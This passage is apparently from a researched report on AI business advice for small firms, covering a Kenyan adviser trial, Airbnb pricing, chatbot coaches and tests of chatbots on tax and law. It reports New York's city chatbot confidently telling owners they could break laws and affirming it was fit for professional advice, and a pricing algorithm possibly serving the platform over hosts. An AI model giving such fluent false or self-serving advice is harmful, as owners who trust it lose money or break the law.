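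The researchers' first explanation was that weaker owners asked harder questions. If so, the adviser would have failed them because no adviser could have solved their problems. In the February 2024 version, the researchers used software to score each message by how closely it resembled a question from a business in serious trouble. One of the highest-scoring messages came from the owner of a failing shoe shop, and one of the lowest from the owner of a thriving cereals shop who wanted to expand. Weaker owners' messages scored somewhat higher, but the evidence for a difference was weak when the researchers compared owners (p = 0.10) and stronger when they compared individual messages (p = 0.04).

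Later analysis gave little support to the first explanation. In the revised working paper, weaker and stronger owners sent similar numbers of messages of similar length, on similar topics, and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues also converted each owner's messages into a list of numbers representing their meaning, and trained a program to guess from those numbers whether the owner was in the weaker or stronger half. The program was right 49.2% of the time, while always guessing the larger group would have been right 51.8% of the time. The adviser's answers were no better for predicting an owner's group. These tests could miss small differences, and a struggling owner may have a harder problem than her question suggests.

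### What owners did with the advice

The researchers then compared the changes owners reported making. Among weaker owners, 39% of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was 11.8 percentage points higher among those with it, with an interval of about 1 to 23 points. (In the published appendix, the increase is 11.9 points from a base of 41%.) One weaker owner reported "Advertisement and discounts", staff training and after-sales service. Another gave discounts and painted the shop to advertise it.

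Stronger owners with the adviser more often described changes specific to their business. One learned of other ways to get power during blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in a cyber cafe. A poultry farmer bought better chicks on the adviser's recommendation and could then sell them for 250 to 300 shillings instead of 150. To check this pattern, the researchers counted unusual words such as "detergent" and "headphones", and found about 20% more among stronger owners with the adviser than among those without it. But they chose the quoted examples to best illustrate the average differences between groups, so the contrast is sharper than in a random selection. Several of the stronger owners they quote also offered discounts.

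The two printed conversations show the same contrast. A milk seller from the weaker half had raised prices after the supplier did, and had lost customers. The seller picked one of the adviser's suggestions, then returned for ideas about other products, and came back for another list when yogurt failed. The owner of a fast-food joint near a minibus terminus, from the stronger half, argued with the suggestions. This owner said that unusual dishes would cost more to make and that the customers had low or middle incomes. The owner also thought customer feedback was less useful than the adviser implied, because many customers were passengers who might never return, and planned to discuss the ideas with the team before acting on them. Two conversations out of more than 270 prove very little, but the second illustrates how an owner can test advice against knowledge of the business that the adviser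 lacks.

In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers conclude that the owners' judgment made the difference. Both groups received a mix of generic and specific suggestions, and the researchers think the stronger owners were better at choosing the ones that suited their business. The article also proposes safeguards, including warnings about tactics that reduce profit margins. *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most*, a 2026 summary from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, adds that firms in poorer countries have less money to absorb mistakes, but one of the researchers belongs to the institute, so this is not independent support. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also repeats the point about generic advice, but it reviews the trial and does not retest the explanation.

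### When a price cut loses money

Advice to lower prices is easy to follow, and the harm it does can be hard to see. Suppose a shopkeeper buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100. She sells 100 a month, for a profit of 2,000 shillings. If she cuts the price to 90 and sales rise by 30%, she earns 10 shillings on each of 130 items, and her profit falls by 35% to 1,300. But her revenue rises from 10,000 to 11,700, so if she judges by the cash in the till, she will think the discount has worked.

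The number of sales she needs to keep the same profit is

sales needed = old sales × (old margin / new margin)

where the margin is the price minus the cost of one item. Her margin has fallen from 20 to 10, so she has to sell twice as many items just to break even. Any spending on advertising would raise the number further.

The milk seller received suggestions of this kind, including a free litre with every ten, which is a price cut of about 9%, and "buy one get one free". At the shopkeeper's margins, the second offer would bring in 100 shillings for goods that cost 160. The model suggested both offers without first requesting the cost of the milk. It is unclear from the conversation whether the seller tried them.

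But the same discount can make sense for a firm with wider margins. Before the trial, the average owner reported a monthly profit of 19,550 shillings on revenue of 40,959, or about 48%. At that margin, the shopkeeper's item would cost her 52 shillings instead of 80, and she would need only 26% more sales to earn the same profit after the cut. A 30% increase would leave her slightly better off. Larger firms weigh heavily in the 48% figure, and weaker owners may have had thinner margins. The example shows only how a discount could have hurt them.

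It also fits the trial imperfectly. In the example, revenue rises while profit falls, but the researchers' estimates for weaker owners were negative for both. A 10% price cut lowers revenue only if unit sales rise by less than about 11%, so if discounts caused the losses, they must have attracted few extra customers.

### Can discounts and advertising explain the losses?

Discounts and advertising probably don't explain all of the losses among weaker owners. Those with the adviser did on average 8% to 10% worse than those without it, but only about 12 in every 100 took up discounts or advertising because of it. If those 12 accounted for the whole loss, each would have lost between two-thirds and four-fifths of their income from the business, and it is hard to believe that a discount or a few advertisements did that much damage. The adviser might also have encouraged owners who would have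 discounted anyway to cut prices more deeply. Or the losses might have come partly from changes the researchers did not count, such as new products that did not sell.

The stronger owners also complicate the explanation, because without the adviser they mentioned discounts or advertising slightly more often than weaker owners did with it (54.7% against about 53%, according to the published appendix). The adviser therefore made weaker owners resemble stronger ones in this respect, yet the weaker owners' results got worse. Perhaps discounts suit firms with wider margins or enough cash to wait for customers to respond, or perhaps the stronger owners offered them more selectively, for example only on bulk orders. The count can't distinguish between these possibilities because it records only whether an owner mentioned a discount, not how large it was or who received it.

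The count is rough in other ways too. The researchers searched each owner's text for words containing "free", "discount", "reduc", "offer" and "adver". They included "free" because free delivery is a kind of discount. But the search would also count an owner who had started "offering" repairs or had "reduced" debts. Otis and colleagues acknowledge that the method produces some errors. Random errors would affect owners with and without the adviser alike, so they are unlikely to have created the whole difference, but they make the count a poor measure of how many owners cut their prices.

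### Was this automation bias?

The trial cannot show whether automation bias caused the losses. Nobody scored the suggestions as right or wrong for each firm, so we cannot calculate an over-reliance rate. The owners did not record what they would have done before they asked, so we also cannot calculate weight on advice, which measures how far advice shifts a decision. Weaker owners may have trusted bad suggestions too much, or lacked the means to carry out good ones.

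If stronger and weaker owners differed in how much they relied on the adviser, the stronger owners seem to have relied on it more, though the evidence is limited. A word in the adviser's answers to a weaker owner was 2.6 percentage points more likely to appear in that owner's account of changes to the business, after allowing for the words in the owner's own questions. For stronger owners the figure was 3.4 points. Stronger owners were also more likely to credit the adviser. Access to it raised the share who mentioned AI by about 10 points among stronger owners and by about 2 points among weaker owners, and the smaller figure may reflect no increase at all. Both measures depend on what owners chose to write, and an owner may follow advice without mentioning its source.

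No owner followed the adviser blindly, as some of the students in Skitka's flight simulation did when they followed every wrong instruction. An owner with two dozen suggestions has to turn most of them down, but the owners may have chosen badly among them. When an owner gets a list of five numbered options, each with a benefit and a set of steps, she can't tell from the list which is likely to pay and which could cost her a month's profit. She may treat all five as safe because they came from an expert-sounding source, and then choose the cheapest or most familiar. That would be over-reliance on the list as a whole, even though she rejected most of the options.

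The trial's records are not detailed enough to settle this. The researchers have the adviser's suggestions, but owners often described their changes in only a few words, such as "Discount. Packaging.", which gives an expert little to assess.

### Other explanations for the losses

The losses could be temporary. An owner who adds a product or pays for advertising spends the money first and earns it back later, if at all. The researchers followed owners for only two months. After the adviser's launch, the typical owner answered the first survey on about 5 September and the last on about 24 October. The first survey's monthly figures may include days before the owner had access. Some of the weaker owners might have recovered by Christmas. But stronger owners also made changes, and their estimated results were positive over the same two months. A temporary loss would therefore have to affect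 mainly the weaker firms, perhaps because they had less cash to spend while they waited for returns, and an owner with few savings might not survive even a temporary loss.

Alternatively, the adviser may have changed what owners reported rather than what they earned. Its suggestions included budgeting and record keeping, and an owner who starts writing down expenses may discover that the business makes less than she thought, which could lower reported profit without any real loss. But this is less likely to explain lower revenue, and the surveys showed no consistent change in management practices, which included keeping records of sales and spending.

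The stronger owners might also have taken customers from the weaker ones. The researchers consider this unlikely because the participants were scattered across Kenya, which has more than 50 million people. Some owners may well have taken customers from competitors outside the trial, in which case their gains would be real but the economy as a whole would gain less.

The trial also used an older model, GPT-4 from 2023, with only a short prompt and no further training on Kenyan business information. The researchers suggest that a better prompt, a model trained on relevant data or more training for owners might reduce the harm. A newer system might prompt the owner for the cost of the milk before recommending a discount, but this would help only owners who know their costs and are willing to share them. Because the trial tested one adviser at one point in time, later trials are needed to show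 whether other advisers produce the same split between weaker and stronger firms.

### Who were these owners?

The median owner in the trial was 26, had run the business for one year and held a college degree. Only one in ten had never been to college. About two-thirds were men, and the most common lines of business were food, clothing and farming. All of them used Facebook and were comfortable enough online to complete several surveys. Money and expert advice were scarce where they worked, but the owners did not have low literacy or few digital skills, so the trial does not show how an older market trader who reads with difficulty would fare with the same adviser. "Weaker" refers only to earlier revenue and profit, and a graduate with a new business could easily be in the weaker half.

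Many of them had also used AI before. According to the published appendix, 36% of all the owners and 38% of the comparison group used ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial. The researchers wrote in a later article that 80% had never used ChatGPT or any similar tool. The 36% and 80% figures cannot both be right for the same group of owners, and the appendix is the better source because it gives the figure for each group alongside the rest of the survey data.

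If the appendix is right, more than a third of the comparison group already had a chatbot and could keep asking it for advice. For these owners, the trial compared the business adviser with ChatGPT rather than with no AI, which could have made the adviser's effects, good or bad, look smaller than they were. But the results did not clearly differ for owners who had used chatbots weekly before the trial, so familiarity with chatbots does not seem to have protected owners from the losses.

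## Do other studies of small firms point the same way?

Like the Kenyan trial, other studies of small firms found that some firms gain far more from AI than others, but they do not establish whether the harm comes from bad advice or from firms using advice poorly. The best-designed studies did not test chatbot advice, and the studies of chatbot advisers had no comparison group.

### Start-ups that learned where to use AI

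*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 515 high-growth start-ups. Koning also worked on the Kenyan trial. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, every start-up received technical training, access to advanced AI models and credit to pay for them. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

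Start-ups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times that of the other group. But the largest revenue gains were at or above the 90th percentile, and an average can nearly double even if most firms' revenue stays the same. For example, if nine firms earn $1,000 each and a tenth earns $11,000, raising only the tenth firm's revenue to $29,000 makes the average 1.9 times as high.

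Stronger firms may have gained the most in Kenya too. However, both groups of start-ups had AI, so the experiment measured the value of knowing where to use it, not how far founders deferred to it. One start-up built an AI system that priced its bids, among other tasks, and went from no revenue to $40,000 in the ten-week programme. This one success does not show how often such systems price bids badly. *AI-Native Firms* (2026), a later paper by two of the researchers, Kim and Koning, is about how start-ups that build AI into their products organise their staff, so it has little about advice.

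### Sales data for eBay sellers

Online marketplaces can run much larger experiments, but these often don't involve an owner weighing advice. One experiment in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) included almost 4.8 million consumers. In it, an online retail platform added AI-generated product descriptions to ones people had written. The AI worked mostly in the background, so a rise in sales would not show whether shopkeepers trust a chatbot too much.

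An older experiment on eBay is more useful because sellers had to decide whether to use the tool. In 2016 eBay introduced Seller Hub, a dashboard that shows sellers their sales, visitor numbers and customer feedback, and suggests improvements to listings that sell poorly. eBay invited sellers in seven waves, chosen effectively at random using two digits of a scrambled user ID. *Helping Small Businesses become more Data-Driven* (Bar-Gill, Brynjolfsson and Hak, 2023) uses these waves to compare the weekly sales of 184,222 US sellers with and without access. Most sold between $10,000 and $100,000 a year on eBay.

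Access to Seller Hub raised weekly sales by 3.6% on average. The effect grew from about 3% in the first three weeks to 6.1–7.7% after the fifth week. Sellers sold more items without lowering their average prices. The estimated gain was 12.5% for sellers who adopted Seller Hub because of the invitation. The researchers treat this as an upper bound, because the invitation may also have reminded sellers to use other tools they already had.

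Only about three in ten invited sellers seem to have adopted Seller Hub during the study because of the invitation (3.6 divided by 12.5). The rest may have missed higher sales by ignoring a free tool, which would be under-reliance. But many had only a few weeks to try it, and those who declined may have had less to gain. Over a third of the effect came from actively monitoring the performance reports, so opening the dashboard wasn't enough to get the full effect.

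Seller Hub mostly gave sellers facts about their own shops, and its recommendations section was still being tested. An accurate count of last week's visitors is much safer to rely on than a chatbot's guess about next week's demand. The experiment therefore shows that small sellers can lose by neglecting good information, but it does not show that following more advice would help them.

### Price suggestions for Airbnb hosts

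Airbnb's Smart Pricing algorithm recommends a nightly price based on data about demand that hosts do not have, and each host decides whether to use it. In *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?*, Zhang, Mehta and colleagues (2021) found that hosts who adopted the algorithm charged 5.7% less per night on average but earned 8.6% more revenue per day.

Before Airbnb introduced the algorithm, white hosts earned $12.16 more a day than Black hosts with similar properties in similar locations. Among hosts who adopted it, this gap shrank by 71.3%. According to the Rotman School of Management, where Mehta teaches, Black hosts who adopted the algorithm earned an extra $13.92 a night, compared with $5.22 for white hosts. But Black hosts were 41% less likely to adopt it, even though they stood to gain more revenue from its advice, so the overall gap widened.

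This evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial because hosts chose whether to adopt the pricing algorithm, and those who did may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not observe. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the recommended prices may fit Black hosts less well, because the algorithm does not account for race even where race affects demand. The advice could therefore have raised Black hosts' revenue without being the best advice for them.

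Revenue is also a flawed measure because it can rise while profit falls. Suppose a host rents out a room for ten nights a month at $100, earning $1,000. If the average changes apply to her, she now charges $94.30 and earns $1,086, which requires about 11.5 nights. She earns about $57 for each extra night. If cleaning, laundry and her own time cost more than that, the algorithm has reduced her profit.

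*Cross-Market Impact and Technology Adoption in the Sharing Economy* (Yijin Kim, 2020) concludes that this kind of loss was common. Kim built a mathematical model of how hosts set prices and decide whether to trust the algorithm, then fitted it to Airbnb listings. In the model, using Smart Pricing often reduced hosts' profit because the algorithm served Airbnb's interests rather than theirs. Hosts with more accurate beliefs about this bias would use the algorithm less and earn more. By this account, some hosts relied on Smart Pricing too much, the opposite of what the revenue figures suggest.

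Hosts do not necessarily price well on their own. In *Pricing Frictions and Platform Remedies*, Huang estimates that the effort and difficulty of setting prices cost them between nothing and 15% of their profit. But Huang finds that the platform's algorithm does not account for the value of hosts' time, and proposes that the platform determine how prices vary while the host chooses the overall level. A host who wants fewer guests could then charge more throughout the year without working out which weekends are busy.

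Kim's and Huang's results depend on their models' assumptions about what hosts want and what bookings cost them. Even so, they identify a cause of bad advice that more data would not fix. An algorithm that predicts demand accurately can still recommend the wrong price for a host if it is designed to increase the platform's revenue.

### Chatbot coaches without a comparison group

MAIA, an AI coach on WhatsApp for small businesses and farmers, is closer to the Kenyan adviser. It is used mainly in Peru, Panama and Colombia. The International Labour Organization's FORLAC programme commissioned consultants to survey coffee farmers in Colombia before and after they used it. MAIA's *Results*, the developer's own page, compares the answers of 102 users who took both surveys. It states that the pilot had no comparison group, so the changes cannot be credited to MAIA. FORLAC is also one of MAIA's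 implementation partners, so the evaluation is less independent than one commissioned by an outside funder.

In the second survey, 55% of the farmers said they had directly implemented MAIA's recommendations, and another 25% said they had partially done so. The share with formal business registration rose from 2% to 17%, or about 15 farmers, while the share using formal financial services fell from 63% to 44%. The survey design can't show whether MAIA caused either change. For example, a local registration campaign could also have increased registration.

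The published figures for record-keeping are inconsistent. *Impact Numbers* (Klinger, 2026), an earlier account by MAIA's project lead, reports a rise from 56% to 78%, while the later page reports a rise from 78% to 89%. The later figure is the better guide because it comes with a sample size and a description of the method. But the page also advises readers to treat changes of less than about ten percentage points as no change, and this rise is only 11 points.

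MAIA's users also answer questions in the chat about their results. Among 239 who answered about sales, 56% reported no increase, although the average was a gain of about $11 a month. On a separate question, 83 of 94 said they would recommend MAIA. People may value a coach for reasons other than sales. Those who had stopped using MAIA could not answer.

Nobody reported whether the recommendations were right for each farm, so the 55% measures compliance, not over-reliance. Advice to pick only ripe coffee beans is probably sound, but whether a sales promotion is sound depends on the seller's costs. In an invented conversation on MAIA's *An expert coach in every entrepreneur's pocket*, the coach suggests a two-for-one menu on slow afternoons. This could lose money if margins are thin, as could the similar offer that the Kenyan adviser suggested to a milk seller. MAIA says it keeps a profile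 of each business and follows up within 24 hours. This might help an owner spot a failed promotion sooner, provided the coach asks about profit as well as customers.

Educate!, which runs business bootcamps for young people in Kenya, reports that incomes rose by 62% among those who received coaching and support on its AI platform. It compared incomes before and after the bootcamp, so the figure includes any effect of the bootcamp. Human advisers were also available. In the earlier Kenyan trial, profits in the comparison group also rose considerably without the AI adviser.

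In *Exploring artificial intelligence coaching's role in translating business training into real-world applications*, Steenkamp and Terblanche (2026) tested an AI coach in South Africa designed to ask questions instead of giving solutions. They interviewed 20 owners and managers who had attended a marketing workshop and then used the coach on WhatsApp for four weeks. When a user struggled to apply an idea, the coach might ask what the business's best customers had in common, then ask for one small action to take that week.

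One participant reworked a business model after the coach asked about margins. Another, who said "I wanted answers", was frustrated at first but came to value working them out. Coaching through questions leaves the decision with the owner, who has no recommendation to follow blindly. But an owner who doesn't know the tax rules can't learn them by reflecting on her own business.

The coach's questions also fitted the participants' context poorly. One participant said the questions "felt imported", and another would have expressed ideas more clearly in isiXhosa than in English. A third had to translate a question about optimising "internal systems" into everyday terms. The same problem in a recommendation might lead an owner to act on advice she has misunderstood, but here it mainly seems to have made people less willing to engage.

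Steenkamp and Terblanche did not measure sales or profits, and they used the chat logs only to confirm how often people used the coach. Steenkamp, who conducted all the interviews, had helped deliver the training, and Terblanche had helped develop the chatbot, so participants may have been reluctant to criticise the training or the chatbot. The interviews help us understand how owners experienced the coach, but not whether their decisions improved.

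### Trials under way in Indonesia and Uganda

Two randomised trials should provide stronger evidence. Cirera and colleagues, a team led from the World Bank, registered *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* in May 2026. They plan to divide 600 unregistered firms into four groups of 150. One group will receive an AI assistant, another business-management software, a third both, and the last neither. They scheduled a first follow-up survey for August and September 2026 and a final one for 2027.

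Firms with either tool will also receive messages about registering the business and about how they compare with others in their industry. The researchers intend these messages to address owners' overconfidence in their own technological and managerial abilities, not excessive trust in AI. An owner who learns that she is behind her competitors may even become more willing to accept whatever the assistant suggests.

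Because of these messages, a difference between the AI-only group and the group that gets neither tool could come from the assistant, the messages or both. A cleaner test would compare firms that have both tools with firms that have only the software, since both groups receive the messages. With 150 firms in each group, the 95% interval would extend about 0.23 standard deviations either side of the estimate unless baseline data narrow it. The loss among weaker Kenyan owners was only 0.09, so the Indonesian trial could miss a similar one. The registration's entry for the smallest effect the trial can detect is blank.

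The main outcomes are technology use and business registration, and the researchers will count owners who say they intend to register as well as those who have. They will also measure sales, profits and management quality. Usage logs can record that an owner opened the assistant every day, but not whether she rejected its bad suggestions, so a rise in use could be good or bad for the firm.

*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson et al., 2026) describes a trial with 332 entrepreneurs in Kampala. Half have access to a customised LLM that helps them understand their customers and increase demand. The intervention runs from November 2025 to November 2026, and the trial ends in December 2027. The researchers registered the trial in June 2026, about seven months after the intervention began, so the registration protects less against choosing outcomes after seeing early data.

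The Ugandan trial will measure sales and profits along with marketing materials, product design and other changes to the business. These measures could help explain the Kenyan result, since discounts and advertising are also ways to increase demand. If owners advertise more and sell more but earn less, the researchers would have reason to examine the advice about prices and costs. They also balanced the two groups on an index that includes previous AI use, which would help them test whether experienced users do better. But measuring over-reliance would require asking experts to judge which recommendations were wrong for each firm, and neither registration mentions doing this.

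### Bad advice, bad choices or ignored advice?

The clearest evidence of bad advice comes from Airbnb, where the algorithm could recommend a price that suited the platform better than the host. The evidence that owners choose badly among suggestions comes mainly from Kenya, where the researchers think stronger owners chose better from similar suggestions. The losses on eBay most likely came from ignoring something useful, and the same may be true for some Airbnb hosts who did not adopt Smart Pricing. The start-up experiment also shows that a firm can have AI and still miss many profitable uses for it.

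These findings are compatible because ignoring advice means different things with different tools. A host who turns off Smart Pricing rejects one source of prices, and researchers can estimate what that costs her. An owner with a chatbot chooses among many suggestions. If she adopts more of them, she may gain from the good ones, but she is also more likely to pick one that loses money.

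## What kinds of wrong advice do small firms get?

An owner can reject bad advice only if she can tell it is bad, and that depends on the kind of error. She can look up a false statement about sales tax, but if the chatbot never mentions the tax, she has no statement to check.

| Error | Example | How an owner could discover it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement of law or tax | A café may keep part of its waiters' tips | Look up the rule at an official source |
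| Invented fact | A typical local wage that nobody pays | Find the source and see whether it contains the figure |
| Wrong arithmetic | A tax bill $1,000 too low | Redo the calculation with a calculator or tax software |
| Advice that is sound in general but wrong for this firm | Accept a large order, when the firm lacks the cash to fill it | Compare the advice with the firm's own costs, cash and customers |
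| Silence on something that matters | Export advice that omits a required licence | Know about it already, or ask someone who does |

These errors often occur together. If a chatbot picks the wrong tax table but adds correctly, it has made a mistake about the law, even though the result looks like an arithmetic error.

### The New York City chatbot that advised owners to break the law

In September 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer questions about running a business. It was part of MyCity, a website meant to bring the city's services together, and ran on Microsoft's AI service. The city promised business owners "trusted information" from more than 2,000 official web pages, including advice on how to avoid fines.

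Six months later, The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024; reprinted by HackerNoon as *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, 2026) reported that some of the chatbot's answers would have led owners to do so. The chatbot said a restaurant could refuse cash, although the city had passed a law against this in 2020. It said employers could take workers' tips, no rules covered telling staff about schedule changes, and funeral homes could conceal their prices. It also said landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is illegal except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. The reporters found similar errors when they asked in other languages.

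An owner who doubts what a chatbot says about city rules would normally check with the city, but this chatbot was on the city's own website. The page described it as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information" and suggested checking answers against the links provided, but many answers came without links. Repeating a question was not a reliable check either. One reporter got the right answer about housing vouchers, but ten colleagues who asked the same question all got the wrong one.

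The reporters chose questions on which a mistake would matter, so their results do not show how often the chatbot was wrong overall. They also could not establish whether anyone had acted on a false answer. The head of a restaurant association said that an owner had alerted him to the problem.

The city left the chatbot online (Offenhartz, *New York City’s AI chatbot*, 2024). Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix it, and his chief adviser compared it to the online map service MapQuest in its early, unreliable days. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the city added a more prominent notice telling users to double-check the answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. The chatbot answered yes when reporters asked whether they could use it for professional business advice.

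In March 2025, the city extended the chatbot to general government services. That December, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot still gave inconsistent answers. When asked about business rubbish, it first said it had no information, then answered the same question in detail. The technology office claimed accuracy above 95%, but it had divided by the number of prompts it recorded, not the number of questions people asked. Dividing by questions gave an accuracy of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. The office also left out of its calculation answers it had marked as having "Room for Improvement".

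Even the better of the auditors' figures, 92.7%, is poor for an owner who asks often. If each answer independently had that chance of being right, there would be a 53% chance of at least one failure in ten questions. At 84.8%, the chance would be 81%. Some of the failures the auditors counted may have been refusals to answer, which an owner would at least notice.

The auditors and the office also disagreed about what users thought. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of the feedback was negative, while the office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, or roughly 50 in 2,200. Neither percentage measures how often the answers were wrong, because people may be more likely to rate an answer when it annoys them, and an owner who gets a fluent but false answer about tips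 has no obvious reason to complain.

In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had seen the earlier reporting and suggested cutting the chatbot as a possible saving. The city had taken it down by 4 February, more than 22 months after the first investigation. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that by July the administration was expanding some of its other uses of AI, such as sensors that analyse street traffic.

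### How often are current chatbots wrong about money and tax?

In July 2026, Saturn, a British company that builds tools for financial advisers, commissioned the largest recent test of AI answers to money questions. Mint's *Trusting AI with your money is subject to market risks* describes how a paraplanner, who prepares the research behind financial advice, put 121 questions to 18 AI models, five times each. Across the 17 current models, 43% of answers were accurate. The figure was 54% for simple questions and 12% for those with several steps. Free models were right 37% of the time and paid ones about 51%, which matters for owners who cannot justify a subscription.

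Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports the other 57% as wrong answers, but many may only have been incomplete. An answer failed if it left out even one point that a qualified adviser would have thought necessary, such as a deadline or a warning. This is a hard standard to meet. Suppose that a good answer needs five essential points and that a model gets each one right 85% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of a complete answer is then

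0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.44

So a model could pass only 44% of the time even though most of what it wrote was correct. An owner can still lose money because of the missing point. Saturn also has an interest in showing that people need advisers, and its questions came from British consumers rather than firms.

Tests on American taxes also used individuals' finances. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave leading models all the information needed for a set of simplified federal tax returns, and the models got fewer than a third right. They used the wrong tax tables, miscalculated, and misjudged eligibility. The researchers work for Column Tax, a tax software company, and recommend conventional tax software for the calculation itself.

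In early 2026, the New York Times gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight fictional tax cases, and the chatbots missed the correct refund or bill by more than $2,000 on average, according to The Star's *A word to the wise* (2026). Futurism's *Using AI to Do Your Taxes Is Likely to Backfire Spectacularly* reports that the results improved only after the testers gave very specific instructions, such as where each piece of information belonged on each form. An owner who could write those instructions would already know how to do much of the return.

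Chatbots do better on questions with one fixed answer. For NerdWallet's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes*, three staff members each asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same seven questions. The chatbots did well when the answer was "black and white", but their answers varied when the testers repeated a question, and they made assumptions about the person asking. A shop owner might therefore get a reliable definition of a tax term but poor advice on how much tax to set aside.

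The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested AI models with more than 22,000 prompts about a wider range of government services, including tax. The models included Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and the older GPT-4o. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that many answers were correct but that their quality varied widely, particularly on specialised or less common questions. Small firms ask many such questions, because a rule may apply only to food stalls, to one district, or to employers below a certain size.

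Small models that a firm could run on its own computer may do considerably worse on hard legal questions. *SteuerLLM* (2026) tested models on 115 questions from German tax-law exams, and a 2024 version of Mistral Small earned about 20% of the points. But shopkeepers seldom need answers to exam-level tax questions, and that model is much weaker than the systems behind today's leading chatbots.

None of these tests gives an error rate for employment law or cash flow. Gamage's *When small businesses ask AI for help, what do they actually get?* comes closer to small firms' own questions. Gamage gave six business scenarios to the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen Chat, without follow-up questions. The 24 answers are too few for a useful error rate, especially as one person judged them. The scenarios included employment law, cash flow and a suspected mobile money fraud in Kenya.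 All four chatbots recognised the fraud and named the right authority to report it to, so they had some local knowledge.

### Invented facts and sums that look right

In Gamage's exercise, ChatGPT invented a salary that could have persuaded a restaurant owner not to hire someone the restaurant could afford. Suppose an owner has $900 a month to spend on a cook, and cooks in her town earn $700. If a chatbot assumes a salary of $1,100, it will correctly calculate that she is $200 short. Redoing the subtraction would not reveal the mistake, which is in the assumed salary. To find it, she would have to ask what other restaurants pay.

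Chatbots also invent rules. In the Saturn test, one told a student that her British loan repayments would stop if she left the country for good. An invented rule can be harder to disprove than an invented price, because an owner who searches for the rule and finds nothing may assume she missed it.

Arithmetic errors in tax advice are hard to catch because a tax bill depends on a chain of rules that few owners can reproduce. The Finance Buff, a personal finance blog, tested free chatbots on one 2026 tax case. The blog's own calculator gave a bill of about $1,640, while ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking Mini gave $325. This single case, about a person receiving a state pension, is weak evidence of how often such errors happen. But $325 would not look wrong to a reader without a rough idea of the answer, and a person who set aside only that much would be $1,315 short.

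A chatbot can also calculate correctly from a number it has misread. Tax experts cited in Entrepreneur's *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* warn that chatbots make mistakes when they read digits off tax documents. An owner who photographs her receipts can catch these errors by checking the figures against the paper, but that takes up some of the time she hoped to save.

### When advice comes from the wrong place

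Some wrong advice would be right in another country. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found that chatbots tended to give American information unless the question made clear that the user was in the United Kingdom. A British owner can often fix this by naming her country, because chatbots can draw on a great deal of text about British rules.

Naming the country helped less at the Kenyan law firm where Abdulhamid and colleagues interviewed staff in 2023, and lawyers there described errors that a layperson might have missed. A partner said that even chatbots connected to the internet gave "Americanised" answers and missed a decisive court case, available only as a scan, that changed how to read a statute. Another lawyer said they lost confidence in an AI tool after an exercise in which its quotations of law raised too many "red flags".

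The head of business development at the same firm asked the chatbot for the creation story of the Meru people of Kenya. It gave one version, then a different one after a correction, and then a third. The changing answers at least showed the user that something was wrong. If the chatbot had repeated the first version, it would have seemed more reliable without being any more accurate.

Output that didn't fit the local context was easier to notice in pictures and sound. The owner of the hiking company asked for an image of a Black man hiking and got a Black face with what the owner called "white man's hair". A request for a Kenyan landscape produced an image with snow. A voice tool could pronounce Nairobi, London and Everest but struggled with local place names, and another owner's cloned voice came out with a British or American accent. These failures wasted time and could embarrass a firm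 in front of customers, but an owner can see or hear them before publishing.

Dictating a question instead of typing it adds the risk of speech recognition errors. A product designer in the study said one misheard word could change the meaning of a sentence. If a trader asks about fifteen sacks of maize and the system transcribes it as fifty, it may give good advice about the wrong quantity. She can catch the error only if she can read the transcript or if the answer repeats the number.

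Some of the workers avoided mixing languages, or switched to English, to get better results. Abdulhamid and colleagues cite two 2025 benchmarks of African languages as evidence that performance still varies considerably between languages, even in systems described as covering many of them. A trader may therefore have to choose between the language the system handles best and the one in which she can best describe her problem.

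A chatbot can give wrong advice because it handles a language poorly or because it lacks local information. If it gives the wrong licence fee for Kisumu in answer to a question in Swahili, it may have misinterpreted the question or may lack the correct fee. To separate these causes, testers have to ask the same question in two languages. When The Markup's reporters did something like this with the New York chatbot, they got similar errors in each language, so translation was probably not the main cause.

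Small differences in wording can matter even within English. The New York auditors got no useful answer when they asked for a summer camp for a "kid 5 year old", but got a detailed one when they wrote "5 year old kid". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also changed the results. The auditors concluded that the chatbot might work less well for people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language. They tested only a few phrasings, and newer systems may be less sensitive to wording. But an owner who gets no answer cannot know that a different word order would have produced one.

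### When the chatbot leaves out what matters

In one of Gamage's scenarios, an Indian producer wanted to export chilli sauce to the European Union. All four chatbots gave her thorough guidance on European labels, but none mentioned the central licence from India's food safety authority that, according to Gamage, she needed. Without it, she could not legally export the sauce even if all the guidance on labels was correct.

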